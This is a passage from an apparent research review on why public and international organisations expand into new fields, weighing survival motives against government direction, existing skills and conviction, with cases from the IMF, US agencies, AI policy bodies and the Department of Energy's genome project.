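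The results also fit poorly with a narrow version of the survival explanation, in which officials expand to bring in money. If that were so, expansion should increase funding, at least on average. Liu did not test this directly but notes that successful expansion doesn't automatically bring more funding.

Liu also interviewed 14 people, half of them in senior positions, with experience of 11 organisations. Thirteen were officials and one was a government's representative. They generally said that new work came from senior managers. At the World Bank, junior staff had some freedom to explore subjects that interested them, but managers chose among the proposals with the main shareholders in mind and then lobbied for support. At the Caribbean Development Bank, staff and many members wanted more projects with private companies. Canada was not interested, and it was hard to get the idea onto the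 agenda, while the bank did more work on gender, which Canada favoured.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a less clear case. An officer there told Liu that a senior leader was keen on climate work because "we must think about the future of the ILO". But two interviewees said that the United States had consistently warned the organisation against climate work unrelated to labour. The ILO's leaders seem to have sought relevance through work that their major principal disliked.

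None of the interviewees came from the 48 organisations behind the AI result, so their accounts support the general idea that managers take the initiative but don't show why European agencies hired more digital staff.

### What IMF staff wrote about

*Global Governance Unbound?* looks more closely at one organisation, the IMF, by studying its working papers. The 2024 manuscript is anonymous, but Liu cites it as the work of Carnegie, Clark and Chung. It does not appear to have been published in a journal.

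The three researchers collected 3,571 papers that IMF staff wrote between 2004 and 2018. They used a program that sorts pages into topics by similar wording, without anyone defining the topics in advance. The number of topics fluctuated between 2006 and 2015 and rose steadily from 2016. Over the whole period the program found 502 topics, including four on climate change and five on gender. Both subjects were rare before 2015, apart from a brief interest in carbon taxes in 2011.

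Some words also changed meaning. Before 2015, "climate" tended to appear near words such as "business" and "investment", because economists were writing about the business climate. Afterwards it appeared near "mitigation", "adaptation" and "resilience". Staff had moved from mentioning climate change in passing to discussing what governments should do about it.

Carnegie, Clark and Chung call the broadening moderate, which seems right, since no single climate topic reached 1 percent of the material in any year and no gender topic reached 3 percent. They also argue that the new work displaced work on the Fund's core subjects, because the total amount of text stayed about the same while the number of topics grew. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since dividing old subjects into finer specialities would produce the same pattern. The claim is more believable because one of Liu's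 interviewees complained that new climate economists were "blocking the hiring pipeline" for traditional macroeconomists.

The order of events suggests that staff took up new subjects before the Fund made them policy. Papers on gender became common in 2016, when the Fund began trying out the subject in its work with some countries, but its first official gender strategy came in 2022. The Fund's trust for long-term loans on climate and pandemics also followed years of research. On climate, though, staff hardly moved before governments, almost all of which had signed up to the Paris Agreement by the time the climate papers multiplied.

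The researchers then looked for the same shift in lending to 106 countries. After 2015, countries where gender inequality had worsened became less likely to receive a loan, and countries with growing damage from climate disasters became more likely to receive one. The climate result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and a disaster can cause the kind of payments crisis the Fund has always lent for. Governments also have to ask for loans, so a change in who borrows may reflect their needs rather than the Fund's priorities.

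### The slump and the American complaints

The IMF had faced a real threat, but about ten years before these changes. *Legacies of 2008* (2021) describes how the Fund became marginal before the financial crisis as its loan portfolio shrank. World markets were calm, and developing countries had enough reserves to manage without it. In December 2007 the Wall Street Journal, which Liu quotes, reported that the Fund planned to cut jobs and find new income. Its new Managing Director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, spoke of the need to "keep the IMF relevant". The report also quotes a former French finance minister, presumably Strauss-Kahn, calling the Fund "a factory to produce paper".

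In an earlier version of the paper, Liu says officials looked for other work, including on trade and oil. Mohsin Khan, who ran the department for the Middle East and Central Asia, said people wanted to work on Lebanon, Iraq and the Palestinian territories, which he compared to countries like Brazil and Argentina in earlier crises. These staff were looking for new clients more than a new field, since they would still have been giving economic advice.

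Liu presents the later work on climate and health as part of the same search, but the dates don't support this very well. When the threat was greatest, the Fund shrank, cutting several hundred posts in 2008 and deciding to sell some of its gold. The financial crisis then brought borrowers back, and in 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, agreed to triple the Fund's lending resources. Climate and gender became common in its research only from about 2015, when it had plenty to do. Managers may have stayed anxious after the slump, but that is a weak explanation for climate papers that came seven years later.

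But an organization can want to stay relevant even when nothing threatens it. A former senior IMF official told Liu that the Fund's leadership always needed to be relevant and tried to stay ahead on whatever mattered to its shareholders. This describes ambition as well as fear, and it fits the timing better than an explanation based on a threat.

The shareholders did not always welcome the result. In September 2023 Jay Shambaugh, a senior official in President Biden's Treasury, urged the Fund to concentrate on macroeconomic issues and said it "should not be experts on climate issues". Biden's government cared a great deal about climate change and supported international cooperation on it, but did not want the Fund to do so much of the work. Scott Bessent, by contrast, spoke for a government that had little interest in climate policy anywhere when he accused the Fund of mission creep in 2025.

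Shambaugh's complaint shows a gap in Liu's measure. A speech at the UN can show that a government values an issue, but not which organisation the government wants to handle it. Officials who expand their organisation's mission because its major principal has raised a subject may find that the principal wanted another organisation to handle it.

### Acting first, but towards the major principal

Liu's combined reading is that officials take the initiative and steer towards the major principal. The earmarking test and the interviews support the first part. The evidence for the second is weaker because it depends heavily on the ChatGPT and climate comparisons, though the Caribbean Development Bank case and the IMF's retreat after 2025 both fit.

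*Limits of Expertise* (2026), a theoretical paper on the staff of international organisations, cites Clark and Dolan's finding that officials take on the preferences of the governments they answer to without being told to. This makes it plausible that a powerful government has little need to give instructions.

The combined reading can become too flexible, though. Liu allows officials either to anticipate the major principal's wishes or to go further than it wants, so the theory can explain new work whether the principal welcomes it or objects. Evidence against the theory would be an organisation that kept expanding in a direction its major principal had clearly opposed, or that ignored a field the principal badly wanted it to enter. The ILO's climate work may be a case of expansion despite opposition, but two interviews are too few to be sure.

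There is still a strong case that governments make most of the formal changes. Rodríguez Alcázar, Jetschke and colleagues (2026) studied more than 230 treaties covering nearly all regional organisations since 1945 and found that their scope had grown steadily. Although staff can influence treaties, only governments can sign them. This growth also weakens Liu's premise that mandates stay fairly fixed while the real changes happen in hiring.

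Several of Liu's interviewees described wanting to stay relevant, which supports that part of the survival explanation. There is less support for the part about danger and money. These officials seek the attention of powerful governments even when nobody is threatening to close their organisation. Principal-agent theory and Niskanen's budget model each explain only part of this behaviour, since the officials are neither following orders nor simply seeking funds.

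An organization's existing abilities probably help determine whether it can expand, whatever its motive. In the January 2025 version, Liu reported that large development banks, which had more resources they could use for any purpose, moved further into health after COVID-19 than small ones did. Liu dropped this test from the later versions, which concentrate on the major principal, so the paper no longer compares the two explanations. A government's priorities could explain why a bank considered health at all, and the bank's spare staff and money could explain how far it expanded.

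The best evidence that staff act from conviction comes from the IMF's research. Staff wrote more about climate change from 2016 to 2018, although Trump had won the presidency and the Fund was one of the 11 development bodies across which Liu found an average fall in climate hiring. Economists who were merely following Washington would have written less. But staff have more freedom in working papers than in almost anything else they do, and managers can let a researcher publish on climate without hiring anyone new to work on it.

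## How often such bodies close, and how often they refuse new work

Liu's interviewees talked mostly about relevance, but the stronger version of the survival explanation assumes that closure is a real danger and that new work reduces it. Researchers have counted closures for fifty years but have rarely asked whether new work prevents them.

### American agencies

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count of how many government bodies close in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed 175 units of the US federal government that existed in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. He counted a unit as surviving if it was still recognisably the same body, even under a new name or in another department. By 1973, 27 of them, or 15 percent, had disappeared.

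Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that 62 percent of agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article, gives a slightly lower figure of 59 percent (251 of 426). Lewis named political turnover as one of the main causes, because an agency is more likely to close once its opponents gain power.

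The two men counted different agencies. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) points out that Kaufman's list consisted largely of old bodies with core functions of the state, and that he admitted it was biased towards continuity. He also compared only two dates, 1923 and 1973, so he missed every agency that began and ended between them.

Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen traced 63 federal organisations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, counting a merger or a split as an end but not a change of name. About 34 lasted no more than 12 years, so Kaufman's method would have missed them all. Another 13 ended over the next six decades, and 16 still existed in 2007. An agency was far more likely to end in its first years than later.

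A Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 percent of the New Deal organisations that ended, so hostile successors can't have been the main cause of closure in this group. Many of these bodies dealt with an economic emergency, and the Democrats closed them once it was over. Their legal basis also seems to have mattered. The eight that began with an executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 31 years for the others. Eight agencies are too few to prove much, and some of them may have been meant to be temporary. But the American AI institute also began without a statute, and it is still young.

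### International organisations

Counting closures is harder for international organisations because many stop working without closing. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement between North African states, held no full meeting for 18 years and then revived in 2012. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, therefore sorted economic organisations since 1950 that had a secretariat and staff into three groups. About 52 percent were alive, meaning they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their goals. About 38 percent were "zombies", which kept their offices open and held fairly regular meetings but achieved little. About 10 percent were dead, meaning they never met and had no visible activity, though they might still exist in name.

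Over a third of these organisations were zombies, meaning they continued to exist while falling well short of their goals. An official who only wanted to keep the office open therefore often didn't need to find another task, though an ambitious official would still want to avoid working for a zombie. Gray argues that an organisation stays active if its secretariat can attract talented staff and has some freedom to make policy.

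Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, studied a much wider population of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) had died, at an average age of 23. She counted an organisation as dead if its members dissolved it, its treaty expired, it merged with another body, a successor replaced it, or it was inactive for more than ten years. Deaths were most common around the two world wars and rose again after the Cold War.

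But successors replaced 61 of the 218 organisations that died, and another 40 merged with or joined other organisations. If those 101 are not counted as deaths, the death rate falls from 39 to about 21 percent. The International Refugee Organization is among the 218, although the UN refugee agency continued much of its work.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020) separated these outcomes in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*. They sampled 150 organisations, mostly at random, from a database of 534 and followed them from 1815 to 2014. They classed 36 as dead, 16 as replaced and 9 as integrated into another body. On this narrower definition, 24 percent had died, but the three groups together make up 41 percent, almost the same as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figure.

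| Study | Bodies counted | What counts as an end | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 US federal units existing in 1923 | No recognisable continuation in 1973 | 15% |
| Lewis | US agencies created from 1946 | Termination by 1997 | 62% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal organisations | Abolition, merger or split by 2007 | 75% |
| Gray | Economic organisations with staff, since 1950 | No meetings or visible activity | 10%, plus 38% zombies |
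| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 intergovernmental organisations | Dissolution, expiry, merger, replacement or ten years' inactivity | 39% |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 intergovernmental organisations | Death without a successor or host | 24% |

Whether to count mergers as closures depends on whose fears are supposed to explain the expansion. A merger can end the career of an organisation's head while the staff keep their jobs and pensions. If the explanation is fear of losing jobs, the lower rates, which exclude mergers, are closer to the danger people faced. Mergers should be counted if the fear is that the organisation will lose its independence and name.

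Size seems to protect an organisation more than anything else Debre and Dijkstra measured. In their main estimate for the years since 1945, a body with more than 50 permanent staff had about a ninth of a smaller body's risk of dying in a given year. Only four large organisations in the sample had died: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation COMECON, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. *The Death of Major International Organizations*, a later study of such exceptions, identifies 21 cases since 1815.

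The size of the effect is slightly uncertain. Records are poorest for bodies that have closed, and Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if descriptions of it didn't indicate a sizeable staff. This could make small bodies look more likely to close than they were. They also accept that a large staff may simply be a sign that governments value the organisation. But they checked old yearbooks and found that few organisations had moved between the two groups, so staff losses before closure don't fully explain the result.

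UNESCO, the IMF, NATO and the ITU all have well over 50 staff, and closure was a remote danger for them when they took up AI. The ITU is also a technical body, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that technical and scientific organisations were less likely to die than economic ones. It is one of the technical bodies that survived both world wars. (The data exclude ISO because its members aren't states.) In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that a regional power's exit can lead to reform or make an organisation more resilient, though some other kinds of withdrawal hasten its death.

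Officials may worry about closure more than the figures justify. They may also fear budget cuts or irrelevance, which these closure rates don't measure. But saying that officials have such fears is a weaker claim than saying that their organisation expanded to avoid being closed.

### Whether a wider scope lengthens life

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni writes that organisations with several broad functions survive better, probably because they can shift their activities when one field suffers a shock. Her statistics support this only weakly. General-purpose bodies had less than half the yearly risk of death of economic ones. But on a separate measure, the number of issues a body covered, medium-scope organisations had less than half the risk of what appear to be the broadest ones. Both estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level, and neither is significant when mergers and successions count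 as survival.

Debre and Dijkstra also report that, compared with general-purpose bodies, those with a specific task become more likely to die as they age, but this result is significant in only one of the seven versions of their model. A vaguely worded mandate, which leaves more room for new work, may help a body survive, but the estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

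Both studies classified each organisation only once, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's from the organisation's founding documents. They can compare broad bodies with narrow ones, but not an organisation before and after it entered a new field. Even stronger results would therefore not show that expansion helps organisations survive.

Comparing how many fields old and young organisations cover would not solve this. Suppose every organisation adds one field per decade, whatever its prospects. A body that lasts 80 years will have added eight and one that closes after 20 will have added two, so the broader organisations will have lasted longer even though the new fields did not help them survive. Size creates a similar problem, because large secretariats have more people to put on new subjects and are also harder to close. A fair test would compare organisations that expanded with others of the same age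 and size that did not. None of these studies of international organisations does that.

In the closest thing to a direct test, Boin and colleagues followed 142 independent US federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, of which 74 closed, merged or split. They read each agency's yearly entry in the government's official manual and recorded every purpose added to or removed from its mission. They found 1,029 minor changes (one purpose) and 153 major changes (two or more). Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, while 13 changed it at least 20 times.

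They then compared the timing of these changes with new legislation affecting the agency. Agencies that changed their mission in the year or two before the legislature acted were more likely to close. Keeping the mission unchanged didn't clearly reduce the risk. Agencies that changed in response to legislation were the least likely to close. This is nearly the reverse of Downs's advice, and it fits the view that agencies survive by following their principals.

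The finding is limited evidence about mission expansion. Removing a purpose counted as a change just as adding one did, and an agency already in trouble may rewrite its mission because it expects to close. The test still makes it hard to claim that seeking new work generally helps American agencies survive.

The evidence from individual cases is mixed. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975 to integrate the region's economies, achieved little in trade. After it turned to security in 1990 and intervened in Liberia's civil war, it developed a peacekeeping structure that, according to Gray, is widely regarded as Africa's most effective. The move into security probably rescued the organisation from irrelevance, although governments had to supply the troops.

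The US Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on subjects from health to defence, but Congress closed it in 1995. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate* (2012) compares it with three other agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. Two of them, which regulated airlines and surface transport, also closed. The third, the National Endowment for the Arts, survived, which the article attributes to an active network of supporters. If that is right, new work helps an organisation survive only when it attracts people who will defend it.

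### Agencies that turn work down

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that organisations often refuse new work because their leaders value autonomy more than growth. By autonomy he meant enough independence for an agency to control its own tasks and keep a distinct identity. A new task can bring money, but it can also bring rivals, critics and more supervision. Wilson therefore expected a sensible executive to look for tasks that nobody else was doing, and to avoid those that were far from the agency's core work or would divide its supporters.

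His best-known example is the FBI. J. Edgar Hoover, who led it from 1924 to 1972, kept it out of narcotics enforcement for decades, although drug cases would have justified more agents and a bigger budget. They would also have put agents in contact with informants and large amounts of cash, and a corruption scandal could have ruined the reputation that protected the Bureau in Congress. The attorney general gave the FBI jurisdiction over drug cases, alongside the Drug Enforcement Administration, only in 1982.

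Hoover was also slow to take on organised crime, but he did not oppose growth as such. In the 1930s the Bureau expanded into counter-espionage with Roosevelt's encouragement. That work was prestigious and secret, and Hoover could largely run it as he liked. Under Niskanen's budget model, he would have wanted both fields, whereas Wilson's argument explains why he took one and avoided the other. Dunleavy's bureau-shaping officials, who hand routine work to other bodies, are similarly selective.

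An agency's refusal of new work, like its expansion, can reflect the government's wishes, so it is not always clear who refused. In 1959 Congress authorised the Department of Agriculture to run a food stamp programme, and the department never used that authority under President Eisenhower. Its officials mainly served farmers and had reason to avoid a welfare programme, but the administration also opposed it.

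International organisations sometimes leave a subject to one another. In a 2018 study of more than 2,000 policy documents about counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring, the political scientist Tyler Pratt found that organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to concentrate on different parts of the problem. He defined deference as accepting another organisation's authority, for instance by adopting its rules instead of writing new ones. In counterterrorism, the UN Security Council has urged states to follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, a specialised body on money laundering and terrorist finance.

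Deference doesn't fit the idea that every organisation will compete for every field. But Pratt treats it mainly as a choice by member states, which want to avoid conflicting rules and pool resources, and he found that power also mattered. Deference is therefore only indirect evidence about what secretariats want. An organisation can also accept another body's rules without leaving the field, as the European standards committees do when they use ISO and IEC texts while keeping their own AI committee.

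Refusing work can help an organisation survive. Hoover protected an organisation that was already safe by keeping it away from a task that could disgrace it. A small agency might turn down a subject because a stronger rival would resent the intrusion, or because half of its supporters would object. A survival explanation that covers both accepting and refusing work has to specify when a new task makes the organisation safer, or it will fit whatever happens.

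One possible condition is that the new task lowers the risk of closure, as far as officials could tell at the time. Suppose a charity has a 90 percent chance of closing within ten years. A new task would cut that to 20 percent if it succeeded and raise it to 95 percent if it failed. The task is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 7 percent. Suppose instead that a secure agency has a 2 percent chance of closing, and a new task would cut that to 1 percent if it succeeded and raise it to 30 percent if it ended in scandal. The agency should accept only if it is about 97 percent sure of success.

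The numbers are invented, but they show why the same wish to survive could lead the March of Dimes to take a risk on a new cause and the FBI to avoid drug enforcement. They also yield a testable prediction, that threatened organisations should take more risks with new work than secure ones. A secure organisation's move into a risky field is poor evidence of a survival motive, unless the organisation thought the risk was small or saw a danger in staying out. AI may have looked fairly safe to standards organisations before 2020 because few others had claimed it.

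### AI bodies that closed or merged

One of the four large organisations that ceased to exist in Debre and Dijkstra's sample was the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. It grew out of an international computing centre in Rome, founded when few countries could afford a computer of their own. As computers spread, the Bureau turned to helping poorer countries with computing policy, but its members closed it in 1988. Debre and Dijkstra attribute its end to rapid change in the field and competition from UNESCO, a larger organisation that had taken up the same work.

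The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) faced similar competition. It launched in June 2020 with 15 founding members, led by Canada and France, to turn AI principles into practical projects. Expert centres in Montreal and Paris supported its working groups, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. GPAI tried to expand. Its experts took up generative AI in 2023, and Japan opened a third centre in Tokyo the following year. In July 2024 GPAI and the OECD agreed to combine their AI work in a single 44-member partnership that kept the GPAI name.

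Adding subjects was unlikely to make GPAI more distinctive, because each new one risked duplicating work at the OECD, which had its own AI principles and experts and many of the same member governments. GPAI was also poorly placed to resist a merger with the OECD, which housed its secretariat. The merger would count as an absorption under Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's categories, although GPAI may never have been independent enough to be included in her data. For the member governments, it was more a reorganisation than a closure, since the cooperation continued with more countries.

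Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had even less control over its future. The government set it up in 2018 to advise on data and AI, and planned to establish it in law but never did. The Centre published reviews of online targeting and of bias in algorithms, then shifted from advising ministers to helping organisations adopt AI responsibly. It worked on methods for checking AI systems and a standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use.

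The change didn't preserve the Centre as a separate body. In 2023 the government gave the testing of advanced models to another part of the same department, the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Ministers decided who would get this work, the most prominent new field in British AI policy, so the Centre could not simply take it on. They may have chosen the taskforce because it was recruiting machine-learning researchers, while the Centre's strength was in policy. The Centre's advisory board ended that year, and in February 2024 the department renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The Centre's practical work may still have helped its staff keep their jobs, since much of it continued in the renamed unit.

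Congress created the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as a temporary body, so it had no such room to adapt. It published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October. Its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, then founded a private non-profit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue the work with several of the same staff. Belief in the work explains this at least as well as self-preservation. Schmidt had little need of the job, and the new organisation could pursue the Commission's goals after the Commission had closed.

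## How to test a survival explanation in a single case

Closure rates describe whole populations of organisations, so explaining why one body took up one subject in a particular year takes evidence from the case itself. People often assert a survival motive with very little of that evidence because the explanation seems to fit almost anything.

### Why the explanation is easy to assert

Nearly every expansion benefits someone inside the organisation. New work needs a director, staff and a budget, and it gives the organisation's head something to announce. A critic who looks for a beneficiary will therefore find one whatever the real cause was. In the 1990s, for instance, NIST gained a large grant programme whose main advocate had been a senator. To establish a motive, the critic also has to show that the decision-makers expected the benefit and would probably not have acted without it.

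The choice of cases makes the problem worse, because historians mostly write about organisations that changed and lasted, such as NATO and the March of Dimes. Suppose 20 out of 40 threatened bodies expand, and so do 20 out of 40 secure ones. Someone who studies only the threatened bodies that expanded will find a threat before every expansion, even though threats made no difference to how often bodies expanded. To see this, they would also need to study the threatened bodies that did not expand and the secure ones that did.

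### Where the four explanations differ

Evidence helps only where the explanations lead one to expect different things. The table lists seven such points.

| Observation | Survival | Governments decide | Existing abilities | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a threat come first? | Yes, and officials knew of it | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Who wrote the first proposal? | Leaders or staff | A minister, legislature or member state | Whoever needed the job done | Specialists, inside or close to the body |
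| Does the task fit existing skills? | Loosely, if at all | Only if the government cares about fit | Closely | It fits what staff know, but they may need new skills |
| Was money on offer? | Yes, or staff expected it | Yes, with the instruction | Perhaps, but the work is cheap to add | Often not |
| What happened to the old task? | It was ending or losing support | Whatever the government chose | It continued and shared its tools | It continued, and often led to the new one |
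| Did work continue after support fell? | No, staff looked for something else | No | Only while it stayed cheap | Yes, for as long as staff could manage |
| What did similar bodies under no threat do? | They stayed out | They followed their own governments | They entered if they had the skills | They entered if they had similar specialists |

The first and last rows are the most useful for testing the survival explanation, because it differs most clearly from all three rivals there. The row on money is weaker, since officials who believe in a subject will also take money for it. Whether the money came before the work matters more, and Liu tested this for climate hiring.

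Nearly every organisation has some budget worries, so an investigator should decide what counts as a threat before reading the files. A strict rule would count only dangers that officials discussed at the time and that could have closed the body or cut it severely.

### An example with invented numbers

In this example, a standards organisation sets up an AI committee. We assume for now that there are only two possible explanations: the staff wanted to protect the organisation (survival), or companies and governments asked for the work (outside demand). The organisation and the probabilities below are invented.

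The survival and demand explanations start out equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The investigator then finds that staff wrote the first proposal while the organisation faced a budget cut. If the chance of finding such a proposal is 0.6 under the survival explanation and 0.2 under the demand explanation, the finding is three times as likely under survival. The odds in favour of survival therefore rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent.

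Next, the investigator learns that the committee has worked for five years without funding. Staff who wanted money or security would probably have tried something else by then, so the chance of this is only 0.2 if the survival explanation is right. Companies that wanted the standard could have kept sending experts at their own expense, so the chance is 0.5 if the demand explanation is right. Multiplying the earlier odds of 3 to 1 by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, gives odds of 1.2 to 1 in favor of the survival explanation, a probability of about 55 percent.

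An investigator who stopped after the first document would have reported a fairly good case for the survival explanation. The evidence from the two documents almost cancels out, so the answer depends mainly on how likely the investigator thought the explanation was before reading them. Someone who began by giving it a 20 percent chance would end at 23 percent.

The answer also depends on which explanations are compared. Suppose conviction is added as a third, and each explanation starts with a one-third chance. If the two observations have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 under conviction, multiplying each explanation's two probabilities gives 0.12 for survival, 0.10 for demand and 0.24 for conviction. Dividing each product by their total gives survival a 26 percent chance and conviction 52 percent. Survival had looked about twice as likely when conviction, a good rival explanation, was left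 out.

Multiplying in this way is safe only if the observations are separate evidence. Two memos that repeat the same remark from one meeting should count once.

### Process tracing

Political scientists call this method process tracing. BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing*, written for people who assess public programmes, describes it as using clues within a case to decide between possible explanations. The method sorts clues into four tests, based on how much passing would strengthen an explanation and how much failing would weaken it. An essay in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* notes that the tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, which the example above also uses.

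The next table applies that arithmetic to the four tests. It again starts from even odds and uses invented probabilities.

| Test, with an example for survival | Chance of finding it if survival is right | Chance if it is wrong | Survival's probability if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind: staff made the proposal during a budget threat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% | 33% |
| Hoop: officials knew of a serious threat before they acted | 0.95 | 0.4 | 70% | 8% |
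| Smoking gun: a private note in which leaders say they need the work to stay open | 0.2 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive: full minutes in which leaders weigh their reasons and put survival first | 0.9 | 0.02 | 98% | 9% |

A survival explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing adds little support. If officials knew of no threat to their organization, the explanation is very unlikely, while if they did know of one, it is only somewhat more likely than before. A smoking gun, such as a leader's note admitting the survival motive, would be strong evidence for the explanation. Leaders rarely write such notes, so failing to find one hardly weakens it. Basil O'Connor's remark at the March of Dimes that his product was about to become obsolete comes close to a smoking gun. Doubly decisive evidence would settle the matter, but BetterEvaluation warns that evaluators rarely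 have any.

In practice the tests are less clear-cut than their names suggest. An investigator who is unsure whether officials took a threat seriously has only straw-in-the-wind evidence. Real cases also mix the explanations, so proof of one motive need not count against another.

### The Department of Energy and the human genome

In 1986 the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons, became the first federal agency to start planning to sequence the human genome. Critics charged that the weapons laboratories just wanted new work.

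The case is unusually well documented because Cook-Deegan, who wrote *The Human Genome Project*, studied it as it happened. He was a physician who followed the subject for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. He began formal interviews in January 1987, about a year after the first memos, and many officials opened their files to him. But he was also a minor participant, since he had urged his office to study the project, and he mostly copied the documents that the decision-makers thought important.

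The best-known evidence for the charge is a meeting on the future of the national laboratories on 2 May 1987. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico asked, "What happens if peace breaks out?" The two big laboratories in his state worked mostly on weapons and defence, and he wanted a mission for them that did not depend on the Cold War. Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), suggested research on the genome. Domenici then introduced a bill to give the department the job.

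By then, however, the department's plan was 17 months old. Domenici's question explains why a powerful senator backed the plan, but not where the plan came from. When officials wrote the first memos in December 1985, President Reagan's defence build-up was still under way. Reagan's 1980 campaign promise to abolish the department was a real threat, but Congress never agreed to it, and Cook-Deegan doesn't connect it with the genome plan. On the evidence he gathered, the strong version of the survival explanation fails the hoop test. It could still pass if the laboratories' own files showed that their directors were already worried in 1985.

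Charles DeLisi, a computational biologist who had recently become head of the department's Office of Health and Environmental Research, came up with the plan for a dedicated project while reading a draft report on ways to detect inherited mutations. He and a colleague, David Smith, consulted the biologists at Los Alamos, who sent back five enthusiastic pages just before Christmas. Cook-Deegan concludes from their memos and notes that the two men deliberately set out to establish "a new mission" for the department's laboratories.

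That is the strongest evidence of an interest in the laboratories' future, but it isn't quite a smoking gun, because an official who cared only about the genome would still have had to present it as a mission for the laboratories he could fund. DeLisi and his superior, Alvin Trivelpiece, also discussed why the department had less standing in biology than in high-energy physics, and wanted a project that would put it at the forefront. Their motive sounds more like ambition than fear. DeLisi was not protecting his own job. He later said that he would have been far more timid if he had planned to stay in government, and he left for a medical school in August 1987.

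DeLisi was not the first to have the idea, either. Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz, had proposed a genome institute in late 1984. He wanted a project grand enough to win back a $36 million gift that the university had accepted for a telescope and then returned. Nothing threatened the university, so a secure body had come up with much the same plan because it was ambitious and hoped for money. The university never found a donor and never built the institute.

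### Radiation, skills and money

The department had a good reason to be interested in mutations. After the atomic bombings, Congress told the department's predecessors to study genetic damage, especially from radiation, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and the HGP*. In *William Jackson Schull and mutation studies on human cohorts*, Schull, a geneticist who studied the survivors' children, recalls that in 1945 the public worried more about genetic effects than about any other health effect.

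This research led fairly directly to the genome project. In December 1984 the department co-sponsored a meeting in Alta, Utah. According to *OHER Program Director Reflects on Genome Project Origins, Applications* (Patrinos 1996), the scientists there discussed whether new DNA methods could detect extra mutations in survivors of the bombs. They decided that the methods were not yet good enough for the scale of work they could afford. The draft report that gave DeLisi his idea discussed the same technologies.

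The laboratories also had useful equipment and staff. Los Alamos and its sister laboratory, Livermore, could sort human chromosomes and copy their DNA, and Los Alamos housed GenBank, the main American database of DNA sequences. Los Alamos maintains that its scientists had been laying the groundwork for decades. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the project, also places DeLisi's proposal in the department's long tradition of supporting biology.

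Official accounts written after a success tend to make it look natural, so the department's own version needs some caution. Another U.S. Department of Energy page calls radiation the "ostensible reason" for the project and says that officials expected much wider consequences. Biologists noticed at the time that the project was far larger than the study of mutations required. The department's early plans also barely covered tracing genes through families or the genomes of other organisms, both of which geneticists considered essential. The portable-assets explanation therefore accounts for the department's ability to make a credible offer, but not for the size of the project it offered.

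No one was offering the department money for this work in 1985. DeLisi moved $4.5 million from his existing 1987 budget to start it, and by December 1986 he had negotiated a plan for later years with the White House budget office. The department asked for $12 million for 1988 and $18 million for 1989. These sums could pay for biologists but could not have replaced weapons work at laboratories that employed thousands of people. But DeLisi expected the full project to cost $100 million to $150 million a year, so the hope of larger budgets may still have mattered.

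The choice of laboratories also counts against the cruder form of the charge, that officials mainly wanted to find new work for bomb designers. Los Alamos became a genome centre, but the next designation went to Berkeley, which was not a weapons laboratory. Livermore, a weapons laboratory, had to wait several years. Officials thought Berkeley would attract scientists more easily and have less trouble with security rules. Officials trying mainly to employ bomb designers would probably have chosen differently, and bomb designers could not easily have done the biology anyway.

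### The rivalry with the National Institutes of Health

The NIH is a good comparison because it was the main federal funder of medical research, was popular in Congress and had far more expertise in genetics than the department. It had turned down several earlier proposals for a systematic map of human genes. Its director, James Wyngaarden, heard of the department's plan in June 1986 and said it was "like the National Bureau of Standards proposing to build the B-2 bomber". Within weeks an NIH panel advised him that the agency had to play an important part.

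The secure agency stayed out and the one with a doubtful future went in, which fits the survival explanation, but the NIH also had another reason to hold back. Many of the scientists it funded feared that a huge project would take money from their own small grants. At a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that June, the audience applauded the biologist David Botstein when he warned against becoming "indentured" to sequencing. The department had few such scientists to offend.

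The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a rich private charity, had also been paying for gene mapping since 1980, though its existence was not under threat. Its board included Charles Scriver, a geneticist who thought maps would help patients like his. Given these bodies, a threat to survival doesn't seem to have been necessary for entering the field.

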